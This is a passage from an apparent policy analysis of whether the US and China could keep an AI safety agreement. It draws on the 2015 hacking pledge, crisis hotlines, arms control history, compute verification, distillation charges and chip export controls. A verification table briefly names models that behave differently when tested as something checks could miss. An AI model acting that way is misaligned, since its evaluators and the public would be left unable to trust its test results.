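In spring 2018 the US trade representative's office accused China of breaking the pledge. In July the State Department was still only "monitoring" China's adherence, according to Mitchell's *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (2018). The same month, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) described continuing Chinese activity, "although at lower volumes" than before the pledge. Most of the operations that investigators had detected against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology and communications firms, some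 of which the pledge arguably did not protect. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* argued that a press report had made these findings sound worse than they were.

The NSA's Rob Joyce said in November that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the cyber espionage agreement. But he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 (Reuters, *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*).

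The strongest accusation came in December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two alleged members of the hacking group APT10. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security and violated the 2015 commitment. They allegedly broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. The victims included banks, packaging companies and mining companies, which would be hard to describe as military targets. These were charges, not convictions, but Britain reached the same conclusion. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* says that parts of the Chinese government were also breaking their separate promise to Britain.

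Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop stealing, only to avoid getting caught by moving the work from conspicuous army units to more skilled spies. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good and dropped it when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Some of the evidence favours the first. In another American case, three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec allegedly hacked companies from 2011 until May 2017, so that hacking continued after the pledge and began and ended before the tariffs. But deteriorating relations may well explain why the volume of theft rose again.

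The pledge is a close political match for an AI agreement because Xi made it to an American president, it covered companies as well as the state, and it relied on good faith. But breaches of an AI agreement would be harder to detect. Companies could find hackers on their own networks, which is how FireEye could count them, whereas a laboratory that secretly skipped a safety test might leave no trace abroad. China might have more reason to keep an AI agreement, though. The hacking pledge required China to give up something profitable, while keeping weapons advice from terrorists, or keeping control of an AI system, is in the party's own interest.

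### Unanswered calls and suspended talks

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a special crisis line, but Wei declined the call. The Associated Press' *'It just rang'* (2023) reports that China's defence ministry said Wei declined because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

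China had also been slow to respond in earlier crises. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond, according to War on the Rocks.

In 2023, RSIS gave three reasons why China might not answer American calls promptly in a crisis. Chinese officials have little freedom to talk to Americans without approval from above. Leaders also fear that discussing security would look like accepting American military operations near China. And Chinese strategists think that if China can't avoid a crisis, it should use it for political gain, so answering the phone too soon may look like giving in, especially if Beijing blames Washington for the crisis.

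The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. The comparison closely fits the incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026. The need for approval is the most worrying of the three reasons, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage while an official waits for permission to answer. The other two matter less if a criminal group or a Chinese company's own model caused the incident, since China would then have less reason to blame Washington.

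China has also suspended talks to punish the United States over something else. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In response, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, illegal migration, transnational crime and legal assistance in criminal cases, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Xi and Biden announced in November that a range of dialogues would resume, but the balloon crisis followed within three months. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by video in April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024).

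China did this openly, so it wasn't cheating. But it was willing to give up cooperation that benefited both countries, and it would probably give up an AI dialogue too after a serious dispute over Taiwan. An agreement would be more likely to survive if companies could carry it out without regular meetings, for example by publishing test results in a common format.

### Arms control in the 1990s

Johnston's *Social States* is the best-known argument that contact can change Chinese security policy. According to Ambrosetti, its main evidence is more than 120 interviews with Chinese, North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners. Johnston looked for cases in which China cooperated without being paid or threatened.

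The book's account of the UN Conference on Disarmament, which China joined around 1980, is especially relevant to AI. China needed people who could write working papers and argue about technical details, so a group of arms control specialists developed in the foreign ministry. These specialists had a professional interest in China continuing to take part. As the negotiations became more frequent and complex, they took the lead in coordinating China's position, despite rivals in the army and the nuclear weapons programme.

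Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the US nor China has an institution with both the skill to test AI models and authority over national security. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has the foreign contacts but lacks authority over national security.

Signing the nuclear test ban was a real sacrifice for the Chinese army, as described earlier, but it came late. China continued to carry out one or two tests a year while diplomats negotiated the treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018). It signed on 24 September 1996, the first day the treaty was open for signature. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which has never come into force.

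Critics accept that China's behaviour changed but question why. Ambrosetti doubts the motives most where the book relies on official speeches and media coverage. Olson points out that the interviews were anonymous, and that Chinese thinking may have changed since they took place between 1996 and 2001. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, by Gill and Medeiros, also describes a remarkable change. China signed three major treaties it had attacked for years and began to control sensitive exports by law. Gill and Medeiros look for causes inside China as well as abroad.

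China's arms control record in the 1990s is a looser comparison with AI than the hacking pledge is. China was then a newcomer to arms control and wanted acceptance from the established powers. In AI it is one of the two leading countries and has founded its own international organisation. Kimmel thinks China's present nuclear policy is a better guide, since Beijing appears to be building towards parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. That is a good reason to doubt that China would accept a cap on its models' capabilities while American models are ahead. It is a weaker reason to doubt that China would agree to shared testing methods, which would not keep it in second place.

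### Would the United States keep it?

Chinese analysts also doubt that Washington would keep an agreement, and cite its withdrawals from earlier ones. When Obama and Xi announced the hacking pledge, Xi said they both welcomed the new Iran nuclear deal, and both promised to work for a climate agreement in Paris. President Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018 and has since taken it out of the Paris Agreement twice. In 2019 he also withdrew from a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, after accusing Moscow of violating it.

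Leaving an agreement openly is more honest than cheating, but it can do just as much harm to a partner that has already made sacrifices to comply. An AI agreement backed only by a US president's promise could end with the next election. If Chinese officials expect that, they have less reason to accept anything that would slow their companies down, and more reason to keep a forbidden project going in secret.

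### What each side could check

Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and the test ban's monitoring organisation detected North Korea's tests from abroad. The nearest thing in AI is a very large training run, because it needs so much equipment. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations, the level at which California's Senate Bill 53 begins to apply, and wants to finish in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and might manage 40 per cent of that in practice. The developer would need:

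10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. A site like that is hard to hide from satellites. But a training run one-tenth the size needs about 3,200 chips, which could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

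| Subject of a promise | How the other side could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Satellite images, electricity use, visits to declared sites | Smaller runs, or one run split between sites |
| Chip use | Sales records, chip counts, logs kept by the hardware | Smuggled or undeclared chips, false logs |
| Published test results | Repeating the tests on the same model | Bad results the developer left out, models that behave differently when tested |
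| Secret models | Whistleblowers and spies | Most work at a secure site |
| Downloaded weights | Confirming that a developer has published them | Private copies and what people do with them |
| Intent | Guessing from behaviour | Any motive that fits the same behaviour |

Site visits and hardware logs would require each government to let a rival near some of its most valuable computers. One proposal, Plan A, envisages declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. Kimmel criticises it because China is reluctant to offer the openness such agreements need. The United States might be just as reluctant.

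Test results are the easiest to check, especially for open-weight models. CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai to download GLM-5.2 and run its own tests. A promise to test every model for help with biological weapons and publish the results would be fairly easy to check once each model was public. A promise not to "knowingly" help terrorists would repeat the main weakness of the 2015 pledge because, as Kimmel notes of that pledge, neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

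### What former negotiators expect

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled people with experience of talks between the US and China. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were participants in Track 2 talks or AI safety work. They rated 12 possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

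Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. Biden and Xi had already agreed on a statement about nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with the software flaws, but that fixing them would need close cooperation. The Track 2 and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

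When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, nuclear risk again came near the top. AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger from non-state actors also ranked near the top. Kimmel recommends starting with the threats from weapons and non-state actors, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align.

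The difference between the groups could reflect experience. The former officials had watched talks with China fail, while people who work on AI safety may understand the dangers better but underestimate how hard the diplomacy is. The difference could also reflect who agreed to answer. Kimmel found the officials through professional contacts and the other group through contacts and referrals, so neither is a representative sample. With only seven officials, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 would move the group's average by more than half a point. The former officials were also all American, and Kimmel asked them whether talks could make progress, which is an easier test than whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

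## What does engagement cost, and on what terms do people defend or reject it?

Working with China on AI safety could do harm even if Beijing kept all its promises. Shared safety research might make Chinese models more capable, and contact might give Chinese companies more to copy. Critics also fear that Beijing will use talks to get advanced chips and that cooperation makes a repressive government look respectable. How serious these harms are depends heavily on what the two sides do together.

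### Sharing safety methods without sharing capability

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both governments gained from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

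The research organisation RAND draws on the same history in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). It argues that American and Soviet experts could cooperate partly because they had dealt with each other before. The lack of such contact hindered sharing the locks with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons more ready for use, which could have increased the danger overall.

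Some AI safety methods also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Depending on who does the rating, the model may learn to refuse weapons advice or to repeat party ideology. RAND says that developers could also use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, and that research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. Chinese researchers would probably make most of these discoveries themselves in time, but RAND thinks a delay of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

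Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a joint project would advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, reveal secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They apply these questions to four kinds of work:

| Area | Example | Main danger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre, or a partner hides a flaw in the checking tool | Lower |
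| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | Governments steer standards towards their own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or testing software | A partner uses it to build stronger models | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests for help with weapons | Tests reveal sensitive knowledge about weapons | Higher |

Within each area, some kinds of cooperation are riskier than others. Sharing general testing software, such as the British institute's, reveals few secrets, but sharing computing power could directly help a rival.

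This sorting measures each project's risk, but not how much good it would do. A common definition of an incident reveals no sensitive information, but a test of whether a model gives biological weapons advice would be more useful for judging whether the model is safe to release.

Elmgren, Knight and Singer try to avoid this problem in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They want the two countries to discuss how to run tests while each keeps its details and results private. In one kind of test, people with different levels of training work in a secure laboratory, and testers measure whether AI helps them make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance. Testers could compare security rules and choices of stand-in without revealing how they got a model to help. They also favour exchanges on filters and other controls outside a model, but not on the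 model's inner workings.

That seems workable, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used British testing software without a partnership. But a detailed explanation of how to find a weakness can also help someone exploit it, so the experts would have to decide case by case what to leave out.

### Does contact help Chinese companies copy?

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones, "at an industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that hid their origin, and used prompts designed to extract reasoning that American developers keep hidden. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a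 supplement" of how these companies build models. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

The Chinese government denies American accusations that Chinese companies maliciously copy AI technology, but it defends distillation, the practice at issue. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop "smearing China", according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026). In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had said that similar accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). When American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that same month, the regulators called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open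 to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report.

Some distillation is beyond dispute because Chinese researchers have published accounts of it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one of them, a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. The team also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

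How much distillation helps is less clear. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, estimated how much data was involved. Anthropic had accused MiniMax of 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, Moonshot of 3.4 million and DeepSeek of 150,000. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot together would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert thinks that is enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. These figures cover only Claude, and Anthropic published them before the agencies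 made their wider accusations.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation could cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold. If it cut that need to a third, a Chinese company with a tenth of an American competitor's computing power would still have an effective disadvantage of about three to one. Distillation therefore probably helps Chinese companies stay close, but it doesn't replace chips or good researchers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) worries that the gains will last, because a distilled model can help build the next one.

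The alleged distillers did not need friendly contact. They used fake accounts because Anthropic did not sell them access. Cancelling a safety workshop would not close those accounts, and American officials used a meeting to complain about them.

The American reactor maker Westinghouse is a better example of cooperation leading to theft. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describe how a 2006 agreement put a Westinghouse reactor at the centre of China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, organisations tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. But Westinghouse was supplying a complete technology, which is far more than officials hand over when they compare incident reports.

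### Are talks a route to chips?

De la Bruyère and Picarsic predict that Beijing will offer cooperation on AI safety in return for easier access to American technology, then break its promises and ask for more. McGuire, the former White House official, fears something similar because China complained in Geneva in 2024 about export controls.

So far there is little sign of such a trade. Around the time of the May 2026 summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Ten companies buying the maximum would have 750,000 chips, more than 20 times the number calculated earlier for a large training run. But Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that US rules from January already provided for such sales and gave the US government a share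 of the revenue. This makes money a likelier motive for the approvals than any Chinese promise about safety. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none of these chips, partly because Beijing disliked the conditions.

In November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its controls by requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The same article has better evidence for the critics. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against it. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the wish for good relations delayed a security measure. Those relations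 were mainly about trade, but the AI dialogue now runs alongside the trade talks and could create the same temptation to delay.

Nvidia disputes that chip sales are a concession. Its co-founder Jensen Huang said in 2025 that export controls had failed because they spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He would rather Chinese developers build on American technology. Nvidia has a large financial interest in this argument. China's share of its revenue has fallen from more than 20 per cent to about 5 per cent, according to figures in the Fudan article.

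Anthropic takes the opposite view in *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition with China. It has an interest too, because it competes with the companies that would buy the chips. The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Fudan University reports that Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 per cent of shipments within China in 2025. Both figures can be right if Chinese chipmakers have a growing share of a market that is short of chips. The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more customers at home without helping them catch up with Nvidia.

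There is also a safety argument for selling chips to China. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that chips might one day record how their owners use them, which would help each side check whether the other is keeping an agreement. Tighter controls could make such cooperation harder. But Chinese officials already worry that Americans could install backdoors in H200 chips while testing them, so they are unlikely to welcome chips whose usage records foreigners can see.

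### Complicity and legitimacy

A company is complicit in repression when it knowingly supplies something the police use against people, as critics say several American companies did in Xinjiang. A scientist who attends a safety meeting supplies nothing like that, but may make the Chinese government look like a responsible partner.

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always been limited by their need for people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. The earlier finding that Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition gives this some support. Helping Chinese AI improve could therefore make repression easier. Some safety methods carry the same risk, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to refuse political ones. According to Interconnects, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to create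 "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries. Anthropic hadn't agreed to this, but the case shows how easily a general-purpose model can assist censorship.

Ding thinks Anthropic goes too far when it links Chinese progress in AI to the spread of global repression. He compares this to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy, since both imply that technology determines how a country is governed. The research on facial recognition exports partly supports him, since only autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese systems when protests increased, but his argument is less reassuring for people in those countries.

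Legitimacy is harder to measure. De la Bruyère and Picarsic fear that Beijing will help write norms that "permit its human rights abuses". The World Internet Conference framework, which presented China's content rules as a way to reduce AI risks, is an example of how this could happen. Foreigners can lower this risk by refusing to sign texts that treat political speech as a safety problem. A technical workshop with no joint statement gives Beijing much less to advertise. Some people will still think it wrong to work with a government that detains people for their religion or opinions, whatever effects a workshop has.

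### The rival strategies

The people who make these arguments combine them into different policies:

| Who | Contact on safety | Trade and technology | Why Beijing might cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Bruyère and Picarsic | Only with partners that have earned it | Punish theft and unfair trade | It would face penalties, though they doubt it would act in good faith |
| McGuire | A narrow official dialogue | Close every loophole in export controls | It would fear a wide and growing gap |
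| Anthropic | Talks with Chinese experts, where possible | Tighten chip controls and stop distillation | The United States would have more influence with a lead of 12 to 24 months |
| Elmgren, Knight and Singer | Compare methods of testing and safeguards | Keep competing and protect trade secrets | Some dangers threaten both countries |
| Xiao | Regular technical meetings and emergency contacts | Avoid new restrictions just before talks | Confidence would grow on both sides |

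De la Bruyère and Picarsic cite many broken promises. Besides the Westinghouse case, they note that China voted for sanctions on North Korea and then failed to enforce them. But they do not explain how China could earn cooperation on AI. One reasonable test would be whether a Chinese developer publishes its safety results and lets outsiders reproduce them.

Elmgren, Knight and Singer offer a more hopeful precedent. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies. After an international outcry, China punished him, banned unauthorised gene edits that can be inherited and set up a national ethics committee. Many of its rules now match European and American ones, "at least on paper". The case shows that Beijing can adopt foreign standards after an embarrassing accident, but not that it would do so where the rules might put it behind the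 United States.

Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, argues that sanctions and export controls could undermine the talks that Washington says it wants. The Fudan researchers go further and call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". These views are understandable, since Chinese developers are losing computing power while Washington tells Beijing it wants to cooperate. But if Washington had to relax controls to prove its sincerity, China would be demanding the concession that McGuire warned about. Beijing has also proposed export controls on its own AI, so it evidently doesn't think they rule out cooperation.

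### Would a wider American lead help?

McGuire believes tighter export controls could extend the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious threat and want limits on it. They would also be more likely to keep an agreement, because they would expect the United States to use its better models to catch cheating. Treasury Secretary Bessent made a related argument in May, saying the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead".

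No lead of that size has lasted. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The available evidence comes from that smaller lead and from nuclear weapons.

The release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 gives McGuire some support. One Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun. A month later, the two presidents agreed to restart official talks. But McGuire himself says Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue, so its agreement is weak evidence that fear changed its mind.

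The timing of American pressure in 2026 counts against Xiao's view. Washington accused Chinese companies of distillation in April, before the Beijing summit, and again in September, 12 days before the New York talks. In November it restricted access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China went ahead with the meetings each time, and the September talks led to the incident channel, but the pressure didn't produce any limits on AI.

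The Cold War suggests that a country that is behind may accept limits that let it keep building, but not a cap until it has largely caught up. McGuire notes that the Americans and Soviets agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, but neither agreement stopped it from building more. The first treaty to cap long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviets had largely caught up. China also appears to be building up its nuclear arsenal before it negotiates. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and a two-year American lead in AI would give them more reason to think so.

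Another weakness of McGuire's plan is that he wants China to accept an agreement when it has little leverage, which is also when the United States would have the least reason to limit its own models. A wider American lead would probably make Beijing more interested in hotlines and in restraining American AI, but less willing to accept a cap that kept its own models behind.

Anthropic also has a reason to want a lead that doesn't depend on Beijing, arguing that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without enough testing. That is plausible, since some American companies have already made their promises to pause conditional on what competitors do. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing each other even if every Chinese company were two years behind. A lead would make AI safer only if American companies used some of it for testing, and their recent record gives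 little reason to think they would.

### What refusing contact would cost

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that talking to China is a form of "self-preservation", according to Chow. Americans learn what Chinese developers are doing and where they have failed. Spies and published papers can provide some of this information, but an expert can ask in conversation why a laboratory chose one test over another.

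The United States could also learn from Chinese rules. RAND notes that by early 2025, all three of China's main AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how such a system should work.

A complete break with Chinese researchers would sacrifice much more than ending safety talks would. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2015, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing produced one of the field's most important advances, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The laboratory also helped train people who later built China's AI industry, so critics are right that such partnerships strengthen a competitor. Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, so safety research depends less on these ties.

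Refusing contact would leave many dangers in place. People outside China could still download Chinese models, and Chinese companies could still read American research and try to distil American models. Anthropic says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Foreign testers can examine Chinese models without permission once they are public. But without contact, they would have fewer chances to warn a developer before a release, when it can still fix the problem.

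The history of nuclear locks suggests that some of the cost would come later. RAND thinks experts who meet now, even if they agree on little, will find it easier to cooperate if a serious danger appears. But a call during the balloon crisis went unanswered, so knowing whom to call doesn't guarantee a reply. Still, meetings about incident reports and testing procedures reveal little, and governments can hold them while keeping their controls on chips.
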